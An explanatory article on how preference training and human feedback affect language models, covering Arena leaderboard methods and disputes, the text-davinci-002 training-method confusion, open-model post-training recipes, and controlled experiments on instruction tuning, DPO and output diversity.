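The largest ranking comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Arena converts the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A, leaving out ties, is

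$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first. In a fuller listing from about the same time, proprietary models took the first 19 places. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 20th with 1,487 points, against 1,526 for the leader. With a 39-point lead, the top proprietary model should win about 56% of its contests with the top open one. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 would equal a lead of about 300 points. The voters and prompts are different, so the two leads are only roughly comparable, but the current one is clearly much smaller.

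The order also depends on the prompts. When Arena counts only hard prompts in English, Kimi K3 moves up to 11th.

The gap has also widened and narrowed. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, proprietary models led by an enormous margin in 2023, the two groups were roughly level for nearly a year after the release of the open model DeepSeek R1, and proprietary models pulled ahead again in 2026. Preference training was already common among open models by then, so a lack of it can't be the main reason for the 2026 gap.

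Older models further down the list are more informative about tuning. LLaMA 13B, which seems to be the only plain base model in the ranking, is 426th out of 427. Alpaca 13B, made from LLaMA by demonstration tuning without preference training, is only ten places higher, at 416th. Tülu 3 70B, an open model with preference training, is 311th, ahead of the June 2023 version of the proprietary GPT-4 at 318th. These ranks show that whether a model is open predicts little by itself about how people rate it. The models also differ in age and base, so the ranks don't measure the effect of any training stage.

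Arena's treatment of the two groups has been disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta was the most extreme case, testing 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Llama 4 has open weights, so private testing has helped open models too. The paper also found that Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data on what voters like. The software developer Simon Willison noted that some of the critics had submitted their own open-weight models to Arena.

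Picking the best of many scores inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants, each measured to within 10 points at 95% confidence, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. That is enough to change several ranks near the top, but not to explain a lead of 39 points. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has since September 2025 marked scores as preliminary for models it first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive after release.

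### Correcting for length and style

Voters may also reward the look of an answer. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control, which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The method adds these features to the statistical model behind the ratings:

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

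Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature inferred from the votes. The corrected ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

In the most detailed recent study of such corrections, *What Wins a Vote*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After they accounted for the models and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal answers, this would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. When they added length and language features, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, and a more varied vocabulary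 was associated with 17% higher odds.

These effects are modest on a single vote, but they add up because models repeat their habits in every answer. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. When only formatting was corrected, most of the models that fell furthest had open weights, including three Qwen3 models, while the proprietary GPT-5.3 and o4-mini rose. Exceptions included the proprietary Mistral Medium, which dropped from 2nd to 15th.

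Arena's own lists show a similar pattern. Open-weight models take 11 of the first 50 places without style control and 7 with it. With style control, one Xiaomi model falls from 11th to 31st, and one of OpenAI's proprietary models rises from 43rd to 23rd. The list without style control is somewhat older, so new models and new votes account for part of these changes. In 2024, style control helped at least one open model, lifting Llama 3.1 405B to third place on hard prompts. Its effect therefore depends on which developers' models format most heavily at the time, and it does not inherently favour proprietary models.

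Correcting the ranking may remove some real quality, because a longer answer may be better for being more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measure ability better, so they recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings. The correction also doesn't necessarily remove the link with length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison of ten models with 795 votes, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 without style control and 0.72 with it. The three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, but the votes don't show whether people disliked the brevity itself or what was missing.

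The same uncertainty applies to InstructGPT's 85%, which is a raw share of preferences. Preference training teaches a model to produce what its raters reward, which includes more than following instructions. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this habit by telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain answers.

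*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive an output is to typical users. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a voter can often tell whether a reply did what the prompt asked. But the vote also reflects accuracy, tone, completeness and layout. In its separate ranking of AI agents, Arena now scores "steerability" by checking, turn by turn, how often users had to correct the model. Until September 2026 the score measured only whether the model fixed a mistake once corrected, so a model got no credit for avoiding the mistake in the first place.

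Even a score like that would probably not reflect the failure described in BLOOMZ's model card, because a chat template would normally mark the end of the French sentence before the model replied.

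## What is known about how proprietary and open models were trained

Researchers can explain a model's ratings by its training only if they know how it was trained. In 2022, many were wrong about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, one of the main models it sold at the time.

### The text-davinci-002 case

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that its InstructGPT models had become the default on its service. In the main text, it explained RLHF step by step and presented it as the core technique behind these models. In a footnote, it added that customers were getting updated versions, made with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication.

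Ouyang and colleagues had used the name InstructGPT for models that did undergo RLHF. Someone who read their paper and then paid for access to "InstructGPT" had good reason to think the models were the same.

One researcher who thought text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF wrote about it on the forum LessWrong under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse means that a model puts nearly all its probability on one output when many would be reasonable, such as when it keeps picking the same "random" number. RLHF was a plausible cause because pretraining penalizes a model for assigning an output more probability than the data warrant, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores highest, which tends to make the alternatives less likely.

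*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then corrected the assumption that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, after several sources said it wasn't. The researcher couldn't remember where the assumption had come from, and had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected. The observations still stood, but RLHF couldn't explain them in this model. Models with RLHF seemed to show mode collapse too, so apparently more than one training method could produce it.

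Later in 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, which clarified how it had trained them. It trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called "FeedME", which is supervised tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It had trained text-davinci-001 and two smaller models in the same way. For text-davinci-003, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead.

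The index also introduced the name GPT-3.5 for a newer series that included text-davinci-002. Outsiders had assumed that this model was a tuned GPT-3. Comparing it with the original GPT-3 couldn't measure the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 was built on a different base model and wasn't tuned with RLHF.

Some readers later accused OpenAI of lying about its research. Others replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, although they agreed that the documentation was easy to misread and that the company did little to clear up the confusion. The critics asked for one example of someone who had read the documentation correctly before the index came out.

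It seems fair to call the main text misleading, because it described RLHF and then told customers that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default. But it is hard to call this a lie, because the footnote disclosed in January that the method was different.

### Why the outputs didn't reveal the method

Tuning on highly rated samples can have much the same effect as RLHF. Suppose an earlier model writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$, and a labeller gives that reply a 7 with probability $a(x,y)$. If the developer keeps only the replies rated 7, their distribution is

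$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

Supervised tuning on these replies moves the model towards $q$. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the model that maximizes the objective given earlier is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Both formulas multiply the old probability of a reply by a factor that is larger for better-liked replies, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If the samples come from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and the reward $r$ equals $\beta\log a$, the two formulas give the same result.

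In an example with invented numbers, the earlier model receives the French prompt without its full stop, and it translates the prompt in half of its samples and continues the French in the other half. Labellers give 60% of the translations and 2% of the continuations a score of 7. From 1,000 samples, the developer keeps those scored 7, which are 300 translations and 10 continuations, so about 97% of the new training examples are translations. RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ would reach the same 97% if the reward model scored translations 0.34 higher than continuations, since $e^{3.4}$ is about 30, the ratio of 60% to 2%.

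Real training falls short of these ideal results. RLHF also keeps sampling from the model as it changes, so it can respond to new mistakes, while FeedME trains the model to imitate a fixed set of replies. The two methods could therefore produce different models in practice. But a tester who got translations 97% of the time couldn't tell from that rate which method the developer had used, or whether the demonstrations alone would have been enough.

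RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. According to a reader's comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike said that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If any of those earlier models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have reproduced their behavior without any reinforcement learning of its own. The open model Alpaca is a clearer case, because its developers tuned it on replies written by text-davinci-003.

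Readers also disagreed about what counts as RLHF. Some consider training on a model's own highest-rated samples a kind of reinforcement learning, particularly when the developer repeats the process. Here, RLHF refers only to training that uses reinforcement learning against a reward model.

### What the service adds to the prompt

An outsider who uses a proprietary model doesn't control all of its input. The user supplies a prompt $x$, the service combines it with a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and puts both into a template $T$. The reply is then a sample from

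$$\pi_\theta\big(y\mid T(s,x)\big)$$

The user sees $x$ and $y$. If a model starts giving longer answers or stops continuing French sentences, the company might have retrained the parameters $\theta$, rewritten $s$ or changed $T$.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published examples of such hidden input for its open-weight model V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "Think Max" mode in which the developers add an instruction to the start of the system prompt telling the model to be extremely thorough. They also trained the modes with different length penalties and context windows, so the extra effort in this mode comes partly from the prompt and partly from training. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell how much each contributed.

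DeepSeek also adds special tokens for background tasks. One, placed directly after the user's text, makes the model write a search query instead of a reply. Another makes it classify the subject of the prompt. The user never sees these tokens, which change the kind of text the model writes without changing the user's words or the model's parameters.

The interface also mattered in an experiment on writing style. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of English and Czech texts to continue in the same style. The base models continued the texts without instruction. The tuned models tended to treat a text as a problem to solve, for example by summarizing it, rating it or answering questions in it, so the researchers had to add a system prompt asking for a continuation.

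GPT-3.5-turbo was an exception when Milička and colleagues used it in completion mode, where the user's text isn't presented as a turn in a chat. They say that it had undergone RLHF, yet it could generate Czech continuations without a system prompt. This is some evidence that a model trained with human feedback can still continue text when the chat format is missing. It is weaker evidence than a test on open weights would be, because outsiders can't check whether OpenAI ran the same parameters behind the chat and completion interfaces.

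The paper also shows how hard it is to describe a proprietary model's training. It says that the Claude models use "constitutional AI" rather than RLHF. In constitutional AI, a model judges replies against written principles. Anthropic's original 2022 version replaced human judgements with model judgements for harmlessness, but still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

### The end of OpenAI's completion models

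An outsider could avoid some of these problems by sending plain text to a model and letting it continue, but OpenAI has gradually removed that option. It withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now compare the first, trained with FeedME, with the second, trained with RLHF.

OpenAI kept its base model davinci-002 available until September 2026. It set the same shutdown date for the smaller babbage-002 and for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model for the same interface. The completion versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were due to shut down on 23 October, along with customers' own fine-tuned copies of davinci-002. Microsoft had listed davinci-002 as a legacy model on its Azure cloud service, with the date 27 January 2025. A customer collected the dates in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

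The status of the Completions endpoint, the web address to which programs send requests for raw completion, is less certain. A schedule that OpenAI updated in November 2026 doesn't list it among the endpoints due to close. But the completion models in OpenAI's earlier schedules have all reached their shutdown dates, so in December 2026 the endpoint may still exist but have no public model to serve. The best-known source of raw completion from a proprietary model has gone, though another company may still offer it.

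OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its models. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027.

Open-weight base models are the natural but imperfect replacement. Milička and colleagues compared davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before atomic tests, because they couldn't rule out that newer base models had been trained on the output of other language models. A base model might answer a question without any instruction tuning if its pretraining text contained many chatbot replies to questions.

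DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated text out of its web data for V4, but later in pretraining it added agentic data, which generally means records of models carrying out tasks with tools. Its "base" model has therefore seen much more instruction-following than GPT-3 had. BLOOM, released a few months before ChatGPT, is one of the cleaner base models that anyone can still download.

### What the open developers disclosed

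Public documentation shows that BLOOMZ was trained without human feedback. OSAI Index's *BLOOMZ*, an entry in a catalogue that grades how open AI models are, links to the model's weights, its training code, the data for both training stages and a peer-reviewed paper with a 114-page appendix. Anyone can search the fine-tuning data, which consists of existing datasets rewritten as prompts. BigScience's earlier model T0 and Google's Flan-T5 were trained on the same kind of data.

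Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a major open-weight model trained with RLHF, in July 2023. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) describes supervised tuning followed by several rounds of RLHF, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each round began with rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several replies to a prompt and the developers trained it on those the reward model scored highest. This is close to FeedME, with a reward model in place of the labeller. PPO came afterwards.

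A year later, Meta dropped the PPO step for Llama 3. It used the reward model only to filter samples for supervised tuning, then applied DPO, and repeated this cycle six times. Llama 3 went through a lot of preference training, but it doesn't count as an RLHF model under the narrow definition.

Open developers also moved away from human judges. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model, to judge replies. For OLMo 3, it made many of its preference pairs by taking one reply from a large model and one from a much smaller model, then labelling the large model's reply as better without anyone comparing the two.

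Developers then began large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert and Timbers credit DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, with making this method central. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from the base model without demonstrations. Rewarding correct answers can discourage text continuation without any human judgement of style, because a model that only extends a mathematics problem does not solve it.

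Other tasks, such as writing an essay, have no answer to check. *DeepSeek-V4* states that such tasks traditionally required RLHF and a large amount of human annotation. The developers instead had the model grade replies against written rubrics, and they trained its grading along with its writing. They used only "a minimal set" of human annotations.

DeepSeek applied this training to more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then combined their abilities in one final model. The final model, $\pi_\theta$, wrote its own replies and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. With $\pi_{E_i}$ for specialist $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, the loss is

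$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, so the loss falls as the final model's predictions approach the specialists'. If a specialist puts a high probability on ending its turn after "I love you", the final model learns to end there too. The final model receives no preference scores in this stage. Any influence from people's judgements comes through the specialists, much as RLHF may have influenced text-davinci-002 through the rated samples it was trained on.

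Moonshot's models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage in which the model is trained in real and simulated environments, and Nain (2025), in a summary also titled *Kimi K2*, explains that the rewards combine automatic checks with the model's critiques of its own outputs. *Kimi K3* (2026) again highlights reinforcement learning. The term alone doesn't specify whether the rewards come from people, models or programs. GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, went through separate reinforcement-learning stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use, and in principle the rewards in each could come from any of these sources.

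The table brings these cases together. It includes automatic checks, although strictly they are a source of rewards rather than of preferences.

| Model | Date | Access | Demonstrations | Preferences | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 2021 | Open-weight | No, multitask data | No | None |
| InstructGPT (research version) | 2022 | Proprietary | Yes | RLHF | People |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Proprietary | Yes | Ratings used to select samples | People |
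| Flan-T5 | 2022 | Open-weight | No, multitask data | No | None |
| BLOOMZ | 2022 | Open-weight | No, multitask data | No | None |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | Proprietary | Yes | RLHF | People |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Proprietary | Yes | RLHF | People and models |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | Open-weight | Yes | RLHF | People |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2024 | Open-weight | Yes | Filtering by reward model, then DPO | People |
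| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Open-weight | Yes | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Models, automatic checks |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Open-weight | Yes | Reinforcement learning | People, models, automatic checks |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Open-weight | Yes | Reinforcement learning | Models, automatic checks |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Open-weight | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning | Undisclosed |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | Open-weight | Yes | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Models, automatic checks |
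| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Open-weight | Yes | Reinforcement learning, then distillation | Models, automatic checks, a few people |

### Do "proprietary" and "open" still predict human feedback?

Up to the end of 2022, the three proprietary models in this table were trained with human feedback and the three open ones weren't. Even then, not every proprietary model had RLHF. Both text-davinci-002 and BLOOMZ had only supervised tuning, but they differed in their base models, in the tasks and replies used for tuning, and in whether people had rated some of those replies. If text-davinci-002 answered more reliably than BLOOMZ, the reason can't have been reinforcement learning on that model itself.

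From 2023 on, whether a model is proprietary or open no longer indicates whether it was trained with human feedback, even in the loose sense. All eight later open-weight models in the table had preference training or reinforcement learning of some kind. Four used human judgements, although DeepSeek-V4 used few. Tülu 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3 relied mainly on models and automatic checks.

Anyone can download the remaining model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a tester can remove the template and system prompt, which a service doesn't allow. But a tester can't tell from the weights where the preferences came from, and OpenAI says little about the model's training beyond comparing its reinforcement learning to that of the proprietary model o3.

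Developers of open models still disclose much more about training than developers of proprietary ones. Nearly all the post-InstructGPT recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe are for open-weight models. They say only in general terms that developers of proprietary models in 2024 used many stages of RLHF. When an open model has published checkpoints from each stage, researchers can also run the same prompts before and after a single change in training, which was never possible with text-davinci-002.

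## Experiments that change the training and keep the base model

Comparisons of released products can't isolate human feedback, because the products differ in much besides RLHF. A controlled experiment starts from one base model, changes part of its training and sends the same prompts to the versions before and after the change. The effect of preference training on an average score $S$ is then

$$\Delta = S(B+D+P)-S(B+D)$$

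where $B$ is the base model, $D$ the demonstration tuning and $P$ the preference training. What the model learned in pretraining, such as its French, is the same in both terms.

*Represented but misread* (2026) names OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B as base models with known training data and a public checkpoint after every stage.

The design has two limits. A new stage usually brings new prompts and replies, as with InstructGPT, so $\Delta$ measures the combined effect of the new stage and its data. If language models supplied the judgements, $\Delta$ measures the effect of preference training but not of human feedback.

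Ideally, $S$ would include the rate at which a model answers instead of extending the text, but most studies use one of two other measures. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. AlpacaEval has a model judge pick the better of two replies, usually with a correction for length. Neither score measures how often a model answers, because a rambling continuation can meet a minimum word count in IFEval, and a proper answer can lose to a better one in AlpacaEval.

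### Tuning on replies alone

Researchers found early on that a small amount of demonstration tuning has a large effect. In 2023, Alpaca used 52,000 instruction-reply pairs. LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") then got strong results from about 1,000 carefully selected pairs. It proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches the style in which to answer.

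Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how much of even this small dataset a model needs. They took LIMA's 1,030 examples, deleted the instructions and tuned two base models on the replies alone:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \text{empty instruction})$$

Here $y_i$ is one of the $k$ replies. The chat markers stayed in place, but nothing in the training showed which reply belonged to which request. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting the model to produce nonsense.

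The researchers then used AlpacaEval to compare each model with a version of the same base model tuned on the full pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean the two performed equally well.

| Base model | No tuning | Tuned on replies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B (February 2024) | 4.7% | 43.7% |

These win rates reflect a model judge's preferences, but they also help show whether a model is answering. Hewitt and colleagues found that typical base-model outputs have win rates in the low single digits, while reasonable replies have win rates above about 10%. A rise from 2.4% to 43.3% is good evidence that the model had started to answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model still continued the prompt.

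Two of their checks rule out simple explanations. About a tenth of the LIMA replies begin by restating the request, which could have taught the model what a request looks like. After the researchers rewrote those replies, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the markers might also have revealed the task, but Llama-2's win rate was still 41.8% when the researchers replaced those words with the letters A and B.

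A third test suggests why the method works. Let $y$ be the reply to request $x$, and $y'$ a good reply to some other request. The researchers counted how often

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)>p_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the untuned Llama-2 and 77.4% in the instruction-tuned version. So the base model already linked requests to suitable replies, and tuning on full pairs didn't strengthen the link.

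For the French prompt, a base model might give "I love you" a higher probability than a cake recipe, but give more French text a higher probability than either. Tuning on replies raises the probability of replies in general. Once replies are more probable than continuations, the ranking from pretraining makes "I love you" more likely than the recipe.

### Tuning on one narrow task

If tuning teaches the style of a good answer, then training on the wrong style should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base models on five narrow tasks, one at a time, and again compared them with the LIMA-tuned versions:

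| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models tuned on four of the five tasks answered general requests. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poems wrote ordinary prose. The model tuned on mathematics also answered general questions normally, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training data marks a final answer. The fifth model, tuned on chess, answered almost everything with a chess game.

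These models were much worse than the ones tuned on replies to varied requests, so the data still matters for quality. But a model can learn to stop continuing the prompt without seeing the right kind of answer. The result also suggests that multitask fine-tuning is a better way to teach a model to answer than it seemed. BLOOMZ was trained on a far wider range of tasks than any of these models, and its trouble with the missing full stop may be due more to the weak separator in its training data than to the lack of human feedback.

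A possible objection is that the base models had already seen instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. They included OLMo because its developers hadn't intentionally added such data, and they reached similar conclusions with both models.

### A three-rule adapter

Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training. They wrote a small program that adjusts the base model's next-token probabilities as it writes:

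$$p_a(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ a possible next token, and $r(w,x)$ the sum of the scores from three rules. The sign $\propto$ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

1. The end-of-sequence token gets a score that rises steadily with the length of the reply, by 15 points over 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. The program penalizes the angle brackets and vertical bar used in the chat markers, and words such as "I" and "should", which the base model often used to refuse or hedge. It slightly favours line breaks, list symbols and exclamation marks.
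3. Every token already used in the reply loses 1.5 points.

After 100 tokens, the first rule adds 6 points, which multiplies the weight of the end-of-sequence token by about 400. After a four-token translation, it adds only 0.24 points, a factor of about 1.3. This rule alone would therefore do little to make a model stop after "I love you".

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, up from 2.4%. Tuning it on school mathematics gave a similar result. Removing the first rule lowered the figure to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3% and removing the third to 14.3%.

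Hewitt explains in the blog post that base models need the first rule because they tend to "go on and on". The third rule deals with a tendency to write one reasonable sentence and then variations on it.

The adapter's answers are coherent but often not good. The researchers printed three sample outputs without selecting the best, and they considered only one, an explanation of kickball, a really good answer. When asked about the names of US states, the adapted model described the country's size, population and early settlers.

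The second rule partly corrects a problem caused by the test format, since the untuned model often repeated the chat markers it was given. Llama-2 might therefore score higher than 2.4% with a prompt better suited to a base model. Hewitt also doubts that ordinary tuning teaches a model these particular rules. The experiment shows that a simple change can be enough, even without information about which reply suits which request.

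None of the models or adapters in these experiments had preference training. People did write or select many of the training examples, and the researchers used a model judge to choose settings such as the number of passes through the data. But the models learned to answer without anyone comparing two replies, so human preference data is unnecessary for answering, at least by the modest standard used in these experiments.

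### What preference training added in Tülu 3

Once a model answers prompts, preference training might make it follow instructions more exactly, or make its replies more appealing. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each training stage for three sizes of model, all made from Llama 3.1. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

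| Measure | Model size | After demonstrations | After DPO | After checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFEval | 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFEval | 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 19 to 23 points at all three model sizes. On IFEval, it added 8.3 points to the smallest model, 0.5 to the middle one and 2.6 to the largest. Before any preference training, all three models met the constraints in more than 70% of IFEval prompts.

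The 8B model's larger gain on IFEval may come from preference data aimed at exactly this skill. To make some of the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt and write a reply to the easier version. That reply then served as the rejected one for the original prompt. A pair like this teaches the model to obey the constraint, and nobody has to judge which reply is more pleasant. The 8B model trained on nearly 20,000 such pairs, and the 70B model on none. (The smaller model also had more room to improve, so the pairs may not explain the whole difference.)

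For most other pairs, GPT-4o rated four replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the preferred one, and a lower-rated reply became the rejected one. Many of the replies came from other models, so DPO also gave Tülu 3 more examples of good answers, much as another round of demonstrations would have. Tuning another model on the preferred replies alone would show how much of the gain depended on comparing them with rejected ones.

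Another weakness of the AlpacaEval gains is that language models chose the preferred replies in training and also judged the results. If the models used for training and judging favor the same kinds of answer, people might see a smaller improvement than the score suggests.

### The same stages in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 provides a second test, with results from outside the group that built it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an Instruct model that gives shorter, more direct responses, a Think model that reasons at length before answering, and an RL-Zero version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each.

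The IFEval scores in the table use stricter marking than those for Tülu 3, so the levels aren't comparable. The last column shows how often a model judge preferred the checkpoint's reply to the base model's on open-ended prompts from the Alpaca dataset.

| Checkpoint | IFEval | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.7% | – |
| Instruct, after demonstrations | 78.7% | 48.7% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 78.7% | 73.9% |
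| Instruct, final | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| Think, after demonstrations | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| Think, after DPO | 74.9% | 95.2% |
| Think, final | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| RL-Zero, rewarded for following instructions | 59.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, general rewards | 46.6% | 76.7% |

Training on demonstrations raised IFEval scores by more than 33 points in both model lines. DPO then did not improve the score in one line and lowered it by 3.1 points in the other, but it raised the share of preferred replies by 25 and 11 points. As with Tülu 3, preference training mainly made replies more likely to be preferred in a comparison.

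IFEval scores and the judge's preferences diverge even more clearly in the RL-Zero results. Training with rewards for following instructions raised IFEval by 15 points, but the judge preferred the base model to the trained one in about two thirds of comparisons. The model trained with general rewards won more than three quarters of its comparisons, although its IFEval score barely changed.

The 48.7% for the Instruct model after demonstrations is surprising. The judge found the OLMo 3 base model's replies about as good, which suggests that the base model often gave usable answers to these prompts without any instruction tuning. On PRISM, a set of prompts on values and contested topics, the same Instruct checkpoint won 84.0% of the time. OLMo 3 is therefore a poor substitute for an older base model such as GPT-3 or BLOOM, and the table offers little evidence on how to fix a model that often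 continues the prompt instead of answering it.

The stages of the Instruct line don't perfectly isolate the effect of each kind of training either. Its demonstration tuning started from a Think model that had already been tuned on demonstrations, so the Instruct model had two rounds. Each of the OLMo 3 demonstration and preference datasets also overlaps with 7 to 8% of the text in IFEval, which may have raised the tuned models' scores on it a little.

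### The loss of variety

Preference training is often said to make a model's outputs more alike. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and others found in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety both among replies to one prompt and across prompts. To locate the loss in OLMo 3, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured how far apart they were in meaning:

$$D=\frac{1}{120}\sum_{a<b}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf v_a,\mathbf v_b)\bigr)$$

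The sum runs over the 120 possible pairs of outputs, and $\mathbf v_a$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of output $a$. The cosine is 1 for two outputs with the same representation, so $D$ is 0 if all 16 mean the same thing. The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Demonstrations | DPO | Checked rewards | Variety left |
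|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The RL-Zero models, which had neither demonstrations nor DPO, kept 93% on average.

Most of the loss of variety happened before any preference training, especially in the Think line, whose demonstrations came from only two other models. The Instruct data had more sources, and DPO removed more of the variety there. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when the loss happens, whatever the method. This fits text-davinci-002, which gave repetitive answers that people blamed on RLHF, although the model was not trained with RLHF.

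Some of the lost variety doesn't matter to the user. If a base model translates a French sentence in half of its outputs and continues the French text in the rest, it will score higher on $D$ than a model that always translates. To check for this, the researchers also measured variety among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, the programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing failures. On IFEval, most of the loss remained, which means that even the replies that met the constraints had become more alike.

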